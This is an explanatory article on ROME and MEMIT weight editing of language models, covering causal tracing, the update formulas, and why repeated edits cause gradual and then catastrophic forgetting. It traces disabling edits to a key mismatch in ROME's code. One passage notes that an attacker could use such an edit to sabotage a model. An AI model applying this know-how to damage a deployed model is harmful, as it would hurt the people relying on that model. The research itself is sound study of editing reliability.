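# Why repeated ROME and MEMIT edits damage language models, and what this says about locating facts by causal tracing

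## What are ROME and MEMIT, and what did causal tracing claim about facts?

Model editing, also called knowledge editing, changes what a trained language model outputs about a chosen fact by altering its weights directly, without retraining it. Developers want this because retraining a large model is expensive, while facts go out of date and models learn some of them wrongly. Two of the best-known methods are ROME and MEMIT. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one fact at a time, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Much the same group, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, followed it with MEMIT, which edits thousands of facts at once, in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022). Both are called locate-then-edit methods because they first choose a place in the network and then rewrite the weights there. They choose the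 place using an experiment called causal tracing, which also led Meng and colleagues to a general claim about where language models store facts. Single edits of this kind work well, but many edits together damage a model, as Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli found in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024).

Researchers in this field write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is in downtown, Seattle). An edit keeps the subject and relation but changes the object, for example to Paris. Each edit works in only one direction, so teaching the model that the iconic landmark in Seattle is some other building takes a separate edit.

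Some anatomy is necessary before the experiment makes sense. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector, the hidden state, for each one. Every layer adds two things to that vector. Its attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and its feed-forward part, the MLP layer, works on each token's vector alone. For token i and layer l:

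hᵢ(l) = hᵢ(l−1) + aᵢ(l) + mᵢ(l)

where a is the attention output and m the MLP output. Since layers only ever add to what is already there, the running sum has the name residual stream. The model's next-word prediction comes from the last token's final state. Inside an MLP layer, a first weight matrix expands the vector (from 1,600 numbers to 6,400 in GPT-2 XL, the 48-layer OpenAI model in most of these experiments), a nonlinear function reshapes it, and a second matrix maps it back to the original width. ROME and MEMIT change only that second matrix.

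### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues ran the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" three times to find out which hidden states matter when a model completes it with "Seattle".

In the clean run, they leave the prompt unchanged and record every hidden state. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a spread three times that of ordinary token embeddings. This obscures the subject and lowers the probability of "Seattle". The corrupted-with-restoration run starts from the same noise, but at one token and one layer they replace the hidden state with its clean copy, then let the computation continue. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that one state carried enough information about the subject to restore the answer.

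The total effect is the probability of the right object in the clean run minus its probability in the corrupted run. The indirect effect of a state is the object's probability after restoring that state in the corrupted run, minus its probability in the corrupted run without the restoration.

They averaged these effects over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL already completes correctly. The mean probability of the right object fell from 27.0% in the clean runs to 8.47% in the corrupted ones, an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject had the largest effect at layer 15, where it brought back 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. States in the final layers at the last token of the prompt also had strong effects, as expected, because the prediction comes from there. The new finding was the early site, in the middle layers of the network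 and well before the end of the sentence.

To see which part of the layer was responsible, Meng and colleagues restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single MLP or attention output did almost nothing, so they restored runs of ten neighbouring layers at once. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLPs and only 1.6 for attention. Because these figures each come from ten layers, they aren't directly comparable with the 8.7, and we can infer little about any one MLP layer from the 6.6.

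A further experiment supports the emphasis on MLPs. Meng and colleagues restored a hidden state as before, but froze that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values so the clean state could not influence them. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention in the same way produced no such gap. This suggests that the middle MLPs carry out a necessary step in processing the subject's representation, and that this step is complete by the higher layers.

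Some individual facts depart from the averages. For "Mitsubishi Electric" the decisive token is "Mitsubishi", and for "Madame de Montesson" it is "Madame"; the last token of each name contributes little. The peak layer can also change with the wording of the prompt. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced the Space Needle fact in GPT-2 XL and found a peak at layer 18 for "The Space Needle is located in downtown" and at layer 14 for "You can find the Space Needle in downtown". These are only a few hand-picked prompts, but the difference is a reason not to treat the peak layer as the location of a particular fact.

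The broad pattern has held up fairly well across models. Meng and colleagues found it in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, open models with 6 and 20 billion parameters. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) found the same early MLP site in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and even in two diffusion models, which fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. Results for the Qwen family conflict, however. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Qwen-based models the earliest attention layers contribute more than the MLPs, while Park and Jo see some early attention in Qwen only as a secondary effect. Choe and colleagues' main Qwen example has 1.5 billion parameters and Park and Jo's has 7 billion, but it is unclear whether this explains the disagreement.

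### The hypothesis and its test

Meng and colleagues proposed from the traces that middle-layer MLPs take in a vector encoding the subject and output properties the model has memorised about it. In their account, these outputs accumulate in the residual stream, and attention in the upper layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. This localisation hypothesis places a fact in the middle-layer MLPs when the model processes the subject's last token.

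The ROME paper also conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well, because earlier work had shown that swapping the order of transformer layers changes behaviour very little. The tracing data do not establish this. If it is true, an experimenter can pick one middle layer and try to write a fact there.

ROME tests this hypothesis by rewriting one middle MLP at the subject's last token. If the hypothesis is right, the edit should change the fact however the prompt is phrased and leave facts about similar subjects unchanged. Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, and said they did not intend it as a practical method for large-scale changes.

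### The ROME update

ROME treats the second MLP matrix, W, as a linear associative memory, which stores pairs of vectors called keys and values so that multiplying W by a key returns the matching value. The key is the vector that enters W at the subject's last token. The value is the vector W should output there for the model to predict the right object. An edit needs a key for the subject, a value for the new fact, and a change to W that makes the key return that value.

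**The key.** The vector entering W depends somewhat on whatever text precedes the subject. To get a key that works in many contexts, Meng and colleagues put random prefixes xⱼ, which the model itself generates, in front of the subject s and average the results:

kₑ = (1/N) Σⱼ k(xⱼ + s)

The main text of their paper gives 50 prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens, while its appendix describes 20, half of them five tokens long and half ten. Without prefixes, the overall editing score fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

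To find the **value** vₑ, ROME freezes the model's weights and substitutes a trial vector for the MLP's output at the subject's last token. It then adjusts the vector by gradient descent, again using the random prefixes, until the model assigns the new object a high probability. A second term in the loss penalises changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle remains a tower while its city changes.

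**The weight change.** Let K hold the keys already in the memory and V their values, and assume that pre-training left W as the best least-squares fit between them. Nobody can check this, because nobody has the list of stored pairs. ROME looks for a new matrix Ŵ that

minimises ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵkₑ = vₑ

In words: disturb the old pairs as little as possible, but get the new one exactly right. Since W is the least-squares fit, it satisfies WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Adding the constraint with a vector of Lagrange multipliers Λ gives ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkₑᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second removes the unknown V, and writing C for KKᵀ leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λkₑᵀ. Choosing Λ so that the constraint holds gives the update matrix:

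Δ = Ŵ − W = (vₑ − Wkₑ)(C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀkₑ)

The numerator is a column vector times a row vector, so Δ has rank one, which gives the method its name. The column, vₑ − Wkₑ, is the residual, the difference between the output required for the edit and the output the old weights produce. The denominator, kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ, is a single number.

Δ shifts the output for any key k by the residual multiplied by kₑᵀC⁻¹k / kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ. For the edited subject, this ratio is 1, so the new value completely replaces the old one. For any other key, the shift is proportional to its overlap with kₑ, so some leakage is built into the formula. C keeps that leakage small for the kinds of keys that occur often. If the denominator is tiny relative to the numerator, Δ becomes enormous and the edit could go badly wrong, so Benz and colleagues track both the denominator and the norm of Δ as warning signs.

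Of these quantities, only C involves the model's existing knowledge. Meng and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 keys collected while the model reads Wikipedia articles, including keys for all tokens, not just names. They compute it once and use it unchanged for all edits. C is a statistic describing typical keys in the original model and doesn't list facts to protect.

ROME's released code did not follow the published formula exactly, and later experiments often use a corrected and stabler version called r-ROME.

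### How MEMIT differs

ROME as published inserts one fact per update. MEMIT drops the demand that the new pair be exactly right and trades new facts off against old ones. With the new keys as the columns of K₁ and their target values as the columns of V₁, it

minimises λ‖ŴK − WK‖² + ‖ŴK₁ − V₁‖²

and the solution is

Δ = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(λC + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here C is scaled as an average over the sampled keys (the scale cancels out in ROME). The weight λ sets how much the old associations count, and Meng and colleagues use 15,000 for GPT-J. Raising λ preserves more of the model's original behaviour but makes edits succeed less often. For a single fact, the MEMIT formula simplifies to ROME's with λ added to the denominator.

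MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers for robustness, since earlier work had found that smaller weight changes do less harm. In GPT-J these are layers 3 to 8, where freezing the MLPs made the largest difference in the tracing experiment. For each fact, MEMIT first finds the hidden state at layer 8 that would make the model output the new object. It then works upwards from layer 3, whose MLP supplies a sixth of the required change. The algorithm recomputes what is still missing, layer 4 supplies a fifth of that, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest.

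Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (*A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, 2024) pointed out that MEMIT's softer objective and its spreading of edits across layers are independent choices that people had treated as one. When they confined both methods to one layer and made single edits, using r-ROME, the overall scores were almost the same: 89.57 for ROME and 89.51 for MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, and 92.34 for both on GPT-J. They also derived a batched version of ROME, so the exact constraint does not rule out mass editing.

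Not everyone who uses MEMIT shares its original rationale. Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, prefer it to ROME because other researchers report that facts are distributed over several layers. This fits less well with the conjecture that any one middle layer would be enough.

### CounterFact and the editing scores

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records. Each record pairs a true fact with a false one that the model should adopt. They chose false facts because a model initially assigns them a low probability, and an edit towards an answer that was already fairly likely would prove little. One record changes the American football player Percy Snow's position from linebacker to goaltender. It includes two rewordings of the prompt, at least one of which starts with an irrelevant sentence, and ten prompts about other people who are linebackers.

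Three scores follow from this:

- The efficacy score is the share of edits after which the new object is more probable than the true one on the prompt used for the edit.
- The paraphrase score applies the same comparison to the rewordings.
- The neighbourhood score is the share of prompts about similar subjects on which the true object is still more probable than the new one.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, so it is low if a method does badly on any of them. Each of the three only compares two probabilities, so an edit can count as successful even if the model's most likely next word is something else.

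For GPT-2 XL, over 7,500 records, Meng and colleagues report:

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning also applies the new object to similar subjects, and limiting the weight change mostly stops the edit from carrying over to rewordings. ROME avoids both problems and lowers the neighbourhood score by under three points. When MEMIT writes 10,000 facts into GPT-J in one batch, it scores 98.9 for efficacy, 88.6 for paraphrase and 73.7 for neighbourhood, compared with a neighbourhood score of 83.5 before editing.

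Meng and colleagues tested the hypothesis more directly by repeating ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, and they carried over to rewordings best at layer 18, close to where the MLP effects had peaked in the traces. They took this agreement as confirmation that the middle MLPs store the facts. It is good evidence that one can write a fact there. Their ROME scores, though, come from one edit at a time, and none of them measures downstream performance, meaning how well the edited model still does ordinary language tasks unrelated to the edit.

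## What happened when one model was edited hundreds of times?

Keeping a model up to date would require sequential editing, in which each edit starts from the weights left by the previous one. Meng and colleagues already saw problems with this in the MEMIT paper, where they inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J. They used MEMIT to insert all the facts in one weight update (batch editing) and ROME to insert them one at a time. The facts came from zsRE, a question-answering dataset of true facts, and an edit counted as effective only if the correct answer was the model's top prediction.

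MEMIT reached 96.7% efficacy. ROME reached 21.0%, below the 26.4% that GPT-J scored before any editing. Specificity, here the share of unrelated questions that the model answers correctly, was 27.0% before editing, 26.6% after MEMIT and 0.9% after ROME. So most of the ROME edits failed, and the model also lost nearly all its ability to answer the unrelated questions. On CounterFact, ROME declined after far fewer edits. It did well up to 10 edits but was getting worse by 32.

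This comparison changes both the method and the schedule, so it can't show which caused the damage. Gupta and colleagues used the same schedule for both methods and tracked the models as the edits accumulated.

### The experiment

The experiments edited GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) one fact at a time. They used four random samples of 1,000 facts from CounterFact, to avoid mistaking the effect of one ordering for a general pattern. No subject appeared twice in a sample, so no edit contradicted an earlier one. For MEMIT on GPT-J, one sample was extended to 2,000 facts.

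The two baselines were MEND, which trains a second network to generate the weight changes, and fine-tuning of the same layer that ROME edits. The fine-tuning had a cap on how far the weights could move, because uncapped fine-tuning degraded the model immediately.

Gupta and colleagues avoided zsRE because, in about 70% of cases, a model that had learned the answer to a question did not give it when completing a statement. After one ROME edit changed Martha Neumark's birth year to 1904 in GPT-2 XL, the model still completed "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in 1869. High zsRE scores, including MEMIT's 96.7%, may therefore overstate how well an edited model can use the new facts.

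They tracked four things:

- the efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores of each new edit;
- the share of earlier, successful edits that the model had since lost;
- downstream performance on four tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests, with 200 examples per task;
- the distance between the edited layer's weights and the original ones, divided by the number of neurons in the layer.

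The GLUE tasks were sentiment analysis, paraphrase detection, judging whether a sentence is linguistically acceptable, and judging whether one statement follows from another (inference). The worked examples in the inference prompt appear to have their answers reversed. One pairs the statement that Cyrus captured Babylon without a battle with the claim that Babylon surrendered without one, and gives the answer as false. The absolute scores on that task therefore mean little, though a fall to zero is still informative.

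### Slow decline, then a break

Under ROME, almost every new edit took hold at first, so efficacy stayed near 100% and did not reflect the damage to the model. Neighbourhood scores fell steadily, the model lost a slowly growing share of its earlier edits, and its GLUE scores gradually declined. Gupta and colleagues call this phase gradual forgetting.

Then a single weight update broke the model. This happened after about 100 edits in one sample and about 1,000 in another. The model lost nearly all its earlier edits, its scores on the GLUE tasks dropped to zero, and new edits began to fail. The paper calls this catastrophic forgetting, a term machine-learning researchers already used for networks that lose an old skill while learning a new one.

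A broken model is easy to recognise from its writing. When Gupta and colleagues gave the edited GPT-J the start of a sentence about the network that airs *The Tonight Show with Jay Leno*, it produced "CBS CBS. CBS CBS. CBS CBS CBS" and kept repeating the word.

ROME still did better than the baselines during the gradual phase. MEND had lost all its earlier edits before the hundredth edit. Capped fine-tuning never failed suddenly, but it overwrote old edits so quickly that the model retained only a few at any time.

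Models withstood more edits with MEMIT than with ROME. MEMIT's edits took hold a little less often, but the models forgot almost three times fewer of them. GPT-J broke down near 1,400 edits and GPT-2 XL near 4,000. GPT-J's GLUE scores held up well until then, while GPT-2 XL's declined gradually, and it lost the ability to detect paraphrases long before it broke down. The smaller model withstood more edits, which is a little surprising, and the experiment doesn't explain why.

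Meng and colleagues successfully wrote 10,000 CounterFact facts into the same model, far more than the figure of 1,400, but they did so in one batch. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, used MEMIT to put 10,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-J in 100 rounds of 100. Efficacy ended at 54.0%, against 98.9% for Meng and colleagues' single batch. The two teams' set-ups may differ in other ways, but a gap this large is strong evidence that repeated updating causes most of the harm, and the number of facts much less.

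### Disabling edits

The model could have broken because of the accumulated edits or because of the particular fact being edited at that moment. To find out which, Gupta and colleagues took each fact that was being edited when a model broke and made it the first edit to a fresh model.

Under ROME, the fresh model also broke. Gupta and colleagues called these cases disabling edits. Each edit counted as a success by the usual measure because it did install the new fact, but it changed the weights far more than a normal edit did. The average normalised distance from the original weights was 3.339 × 10⁻⁴ after one disabling edit and 8.156 × 10⁻⁷ after one normal edit. The ratio is about 400, somewhat less than the "three orders of magnitude" they describe. They also warned that an attacker could use such an edit to sabotage a model.

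In the same test with MEMIT, editing only the fact that preceded the collapse in the long sequence did not break the model.

The two methods' breaking points look alike but probably have different causes. With ROME, the model breaks at the first disabling edit, and when that edit appears in a random sample is a matter of luck, which would explain why the breaking point varied tenfold. If this is right, breaks between 100 and 1,000 edits imply that editing roughly one fact in several hundred disables the model. With MEMIT, the model broke after a similar number of edits in each sample, as one would expect if damage builds up to some limit. ROME's gradual decline needs a separate explanation, because it began before any disabling edit. Later work traced the disabling edits to ROME's released code.

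Gupta and colleagues acknowledged that both models were small and already old in 2024, and that they had not tested repeated batches. They thought larger models might respond differently.

### Does the damage recur in newer models?

Mostly it does, although the number of edits a model survives varies a great deal. The first broad check came the same year, when Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, made sequential CounterFact edits to several models and tested them on general benchmarks. One of these was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and professional subjects, where guessing among the four options gives about 25%. These are the MMLU scores, in per cent, of two models with 7 billion parameters:

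| Edits | ROME, Llama2-7B | ROME, Mistral-7B | MEMIT, Llama2-7B | MEMIT, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.9 | 62.3 | 45.9 | 62.3 |
| 20 | 44.2 | 61.5 | 45.8 | 62.5 |
| 50 | 27.0 | 38.6 | 45.7 | 62.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0 | 44.3 | 24.6 |
| 500 | not given | not given | 0 | 0 |

As in the earlier experiment, ROME failed before MEMIT, but both methods failed sooner this time. Scores near zero are far below what guessing would give, because the models had stopped giving usable answers.

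Li and colleagues also gave Llama2-7B a word problem about software downloads, whose answer is 366. After 10 ROME edits, the model still solved it. After 50, it wrote readable sentences but answered 9, and after 100 it only repeated "4." After 100 MEMIT edits, the model still wrote readable text, but its answer was wrong.

In the same study, GPT-2 XL's MMLU score was 21% both before and after 1,000 MEMIT edits. That score was no better than guessing, so its stability is only weak evidence for a break near 4,000. The model's score on another benchmark, BBH, fell from 3.8% to 1.9%. Li and colleagues also compared six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Larger models declined more slowly under ROME, but size made no clear difference under MEMIT.

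More recent studies tested newer models. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) found that all of ROME's editing scores on Llama-3.1-8B fell to nearly zero as edits accumulated. They also used ROME on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained for step-by-step reasoning, and its average accuracy on reasoning tasks fell by 2.74 points after 10 edits and was close to zero after 100. Zhang and colleagues applied MEMIT to LLaMA3-8B in rounds of 100 facts. The model changed little for ten rounds, then declined rapidly, and had almost totally collapsed by the twentieth round, at 2,000 edits. Gupta and colleagues had described the same slow change followed by sudden failure, and Zhang and colleagues observed it in a newer model and with small batches.

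Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, using several methods. Three of the five pairings of model and method ended at chance on MMLU:

- MEMIT on Mistral, at 24.3%;
- AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT designed to protect existing knowledge, on Qwen, at 27.5%;
- an aggressive form of LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights, on Mistral, at 21.3%.

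MEMIT left Qwen nearly unharmed, with a drop from 62.8% to 60.5%. Anand ran MEMIT in batches of 100, so the 1,000 edits took only ten updates. Anand also estimated the key statistics C from 20,000 samples instead of the published 100,000, which might have made MEMIT and AlphaEdit less stable. Edit order mattered too. AlphaEdit left Qwen at 27.5%, 24.5% and 51.8% when given the same 1,000 facts in three different orders, so a single run is evidently weak evidence of how many edits a method can withstand.

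*On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (Singh, 2026) reports an apparent exception. In its tests, MEMIT kept all of its edits on GPT-J "through the recorded checkpoints", while ROME lost all its earlier edits by the 25th on both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Singh concludes that weight editing is not inherently unstable, but the paper does not state how many MEMIT edits those checkpoints cover. If they cover only a few hundred, the result is consistent with a break near 1,400. The ROME result may also be atypical. In Singh's table of single CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL, ROME succeeds only 20% of the time, compared with 100% in Meng and colleagues' results, so something other than accumulated damage may have caused the losses.

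Recent work on long edit sequences treats the problem as established. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that methods that ignore earlier edits typically degrade after a few hundred edits, while methods that account for them can last for thousands. In the 8,000-edit tests in *HiEdit* (2026), some methods scored close to zero, and the paper names ROME and MEMIT among those that struggle in this setting.

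### What editing scores miss

In all three of Anand's ruined pairings, edit success stayed at 1.00 and the scores for neighbouring facts looked normal, so someone who ran only the standard tests would have concluded that the edits had worked.

A damaged model can still get a high efficacy score because the score only compares the probabilities of the new and old answers. If an edit is meant to change a programme's network from NBC to CBS, a model that can only write "CBS" passes. Similarly, Meng and colleagues reported in the MEMIT paper that fine-tuning GPT-J on 10,000 facts gave 99.4% efficacy, but the model's text became so repetitive that they described it as complete generation failure.

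The overall score can make a damaged model look better than an unedited one, even when the component scores reflect the damage. After 10,000 sequential ROME edits on CounterFact, GPT-J's efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores were all within half a point of 50%, about what random guessing would produce. Its overall score was therefore 50.3, more than twice the unedited model's 22.4. The unedited model scored lower because it rarely prefers the false answers that the edits are meant to insert.

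Zhang and colleagues point out a different weakness in neighbourhood scores, which can be high simply because the edits failed to change the model. Safety tests are also unreliable here. Li and colleagues found that many methods' scores on tests of truthfulness and toxicity rose at 100 edits, and suspected this was because the models had largely stopped working.

Ren and colleagues object to another common practice, teacher forcing, in which the tester feeds the model the correct answer word by word and checks each next prediction. The model wouldn't have this help in normal use. When they let the DeepSeek model write its own answers, even single ROME edits succeeded only 36% of the time, and the success rate fell to 1% after a full sequence of edits.

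Gupta and colleagues recommended testing downstream performance alongside the editing scores, and a general benchmark such as MMLU would have exposed Anand's three failures at once. But MMLU doesn't detect all damage. Anand also tested the edited Qwen models on facts that had not been edited, giving them one correct, one outdated and one deliberately misleading document for each question. Accuracy fell from 59.2% before editing to 45.4% after 1,000 MEMIT edits. After 1,000 edits with a gentler form of LoRA, it was 47.1%, even though that model's MMLU score was identical to the original's. Real searches seldom return such a misleading set of documents, so the loss in ordinary use would probably be smaller.

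## Why did single edits break models, and why does slow damage remain?

An error in ROME's released code caused the sudden collapses. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) reported it in *Rebuilding ROME* in March 2024, before the paper that first described disabling edits had appeared at that year's ACL conference. They found nothing in ROME's derivation that would make some updates so large, then compared the derivation with the code. Correcting the code stops single edits from breaking a model, but the gradual decline continues because it has different causes.

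### The mismatched keys

ROME's derivation uses one key for the subject throughout: kₑ, averaged over random prefixes. The released code used kₑ in some places and, in others, the key kₚ from the plain prompt with no prefix:

published: Δ = (vₑ − Wkₑ)(C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀkₑ)

released code: Δ = (vₑ − Wkₚ)(C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀkₚ)

For most subjects, the two keys are similar and the swap does little harm. It becomes dangerous when the denominator is close to zero. In the published formula, the denominator combines a key with itself, giving a kind of squared length, so it is tiny only if the key is tiny. In the code, it combines two different keys, so it can be close to zero when they point in very different directions, even if both are long.

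As a toy example, suppose each key has two numbers and C is the identity matrix, so it drops out. Let the averaged key be (1, 0) and the plain key (0.01, 1). The published denominator is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, and the code's is 1 × 0.01 + 0 × 1 = 0.01. If the residual r is about the same size in both versions, the published update is r times the row (1, 0), while the code's update is r times (100, 0), about a hundred times larger.

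The plain prompt still gives the right answer, because the edit shifts the output for its key by 100 × 0.01 = 1 times r, the exact change needed to output the new value. The efficacy score uses the plain prompt, so the edit counts as a success. But the edit also shifts the output for a token with the key (1, 0) by 100r, and for one with the key (0.5, 0.5) by 50r. Every token the model reads passes through this matrix, so almost everything it writes goes wrong.

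Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, independently found the same error and measured the fraction's numerator and denominator. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 for edits that broke the model and 9.60 for normal edits. The numerators differed only by a factor of about two.

### Which facts broke the model

The same team, Yang, Sun and colleagues, had already counted the disabling edits in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024). They applied each of the 21,919 CounterFact edits to a fresh copy of a model and measured its perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. They treated a perplexity above 1,000 as a collapse. ROME caused 77 collapses in GPT-2 XL (about one in 285 edits), 85 in GPT-J (about one in 258) and 21 in Llama2-7B (about one in 1,040). The first two rates fit the original experiment,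 where random sequences failed after 100 to 1,000 edits.

One of these edits changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft. GPT-2 XL's perplexity rose to 6,275, and its accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, fell from 71% to 55%, close to guessing. The edit still received a perfect score for leaving unrelated facts unchanged.

In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the dangerous facts had a subject that was a single token at the very start of the prompt, as in "Minecraft, created by". These models read from left to right, so they process the first token without any other context. Yang and colleagues found that its key differs greatly from other keys. At the layer ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, first-token keys lay on average 0.58 from their common centre, while later tokens' keys lay 13.9 from theirs. As in the toy case, when the subject is the first token,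 its plain key comes from that tight, unusual cluster, but the averaged key doesn't, because a prefix puts the subject later in the prompt.

Two interventions support the explanation. When Yang and colleagues put random text in front of the dangerous prompts, the plain keys moved back among the ordinary ones. Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B normally survive these edits because their software inserts a special marker before the text, so the subject is never first. Removing the marker made them collapse too. It is less clear why first-token keys are so unusual. Changing the first token's position code reduced the damage in GPT-2 XL but not in GPT-J. In Llama2-7B's own 21 cases, the subjects instead end in a full stop, as in "Clint Murchison, Jr.", and nobody has explained these cases.

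Using the averaged key everywhere removed the collapses. In GPT-2 XL, the worst single ROME edit had raised perplexity from 69 to 26,085; with matching keys, the worst result was 71. But only 5% of the edits to these same facts now worked. The toy case shows why, since the corrected update is r times (1, 0) and the plain key (0.01, 1) triggers only a hundredth of it. When Yang and colleagues also put a random prefix in front of the test prompt, efficacy rose to 100%, though only 17% of the edits carried over to rewordings. Most of these edits would therefore work only if the user added irrelevant text to the question.

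Benz and colleagues reproduced the pattern in 2026 with facts that were not in the earlier samples. An edit placing China in Antarctica, with "China" as the first word of the prompt, multiplied GPT-2 XL's perplexity by 50. An edit to "Sri Lanka", which also starts its prompt but has several tokens, did no such damage, nor did an edit to "Germany" in the middle of a prompt. After the repair, the China edit was also harmless.

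This explanation does not fully account for one result in the *Butterfly Effect* study. Yang and colleagues made 107 edits in a row using only the dangerous facts. MEMIT, which had not caused a collapse with any single edit, broke GPT-J and Llama2-7B within 60 edits. The study does not explain why these facts are hard for MEMIT too.

### What the repair left

The corrected version, r-ROME, uses kₑ throughout. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta and colleagues tested it on GPT-J with 5,000 CounterFact facts, first editing a fresh model for each fact and then making all the edits to one model:

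| Version and schedule | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ROME, fresh model each time | 99.9 | 96.3 | 75.8 | 89.3 |
| r-ROME, fresh model each time | 99.7 | 99.1 | 80.6 | 92.2 |
| Original ROME, sequential | 62.4 | 59.1 | 52.1 | 57.5 |
| r-ROME, sequential | 97.9 | 96.2 | 59.5 | 80.2 |

The repair is a large improvement, and r-ROME still retained nearly all its edits after 5,000. But its neighbourhood score fell from 80.6 to 59.5, when random guessing would give 50. The underlying probabilities changed even more sharply. The true answer about a similar subject was on average 26 percentage points more probable than the false one with separate edits, but only 0.16 points more probable after the sequence.

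The paper concludes that r-ROME makes sequential editing possible. But according to its limitations section, downstream performance still degrades at scale, the updates keep growing, and this is an inherent limitation of ROME.

### How edits interfere

Part of the slow damage comes from the leakage built into ROME's formula. Suppose a first edit has made the matrix return v₁ for the key k₁. After a second edit, with key k₂ and residual r₂, the new matrix W₂ gives

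W₂k₁ = v₁ + r₂ · (k₂ᵀC⁻¹k₁) / (k₂ᵀC⁻¹k₂)

The second edit leaves the first fact unchanged only if the two keys are at right angles after C rescales them. For example, if C is the identity, k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8), the second edit shifts the first fact's output by 0.6r₂. Each further edit adds another shift. If the shifts point in random directions, they partly cancel, and the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of edits. If they share a direction, the total grows in proportion to the number of edits. Unedited facts shift in the same way, so neighbourhood scores also fall.

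*Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) extends ROME's formula to long sequences in this way and also concludes that editing is lossless only if the model represents different pieces of knowledge at right angles. *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) cites an earlier analysis that also identifies overlap between the rescaled keys as a major factor in poor editing.

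Two edits about the same subject have nearly the same key, so the second should do the most harm to the first. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) tested this directly by comparing sequences in which the first and last edits had the same subject with ones in which they didn't. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the first edit scored much lower when the subject was the same. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli never repeated a subject within a sample, so their models declined even without this worst case.

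C stays fixed, so it does not protect earlier edits, but an editor can add their keys to it. In the example above, adding k₁k₁ᵀ to C cuts the shift from 0.6r₂ to 0.37r₂, and adding it with ten times the weight cuts the shift to 0.08r₂. Batch editing has a similar effect automatically, because MEMIT's formula contains the keys of all the facts in the batch. This helps explain why one large batch does much less harm than many small updates. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, batch editing of a Llama3-8B model still worked at 10,000 CounterFact edits, while sequential MEMIT and AlphaEdit had both failed after 2,000. The paper also derives a sequential rule that keeps a running total of the key statistics and so gives the same weights as one batch, apart from rounding errors.

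### How the edited weights take over

Repeated editing also increases the norms of the edited matrices. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) made 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B, in batches of 100. The matrices edited by MEMIT ended at more than ten times their original norm, and those edited by AlphaEdit at about twice.

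If a few layers add much longer vectors to the residual stream than the rest, the sum mostly reflects those layers. On 30,000 Wikipedia passages, layer 8 of the unedited model supplied about 1% of the total norm of all the layers' outputs. After the MEMIT edits it supplied almost 40%, and the five edited layers together supplied 85%. Gupta and colleagues argue that this helps the edits succeed, since the new facts outweigh what the other layers contribute. The model gets worse at ordinary language tasks because they need those contributions.

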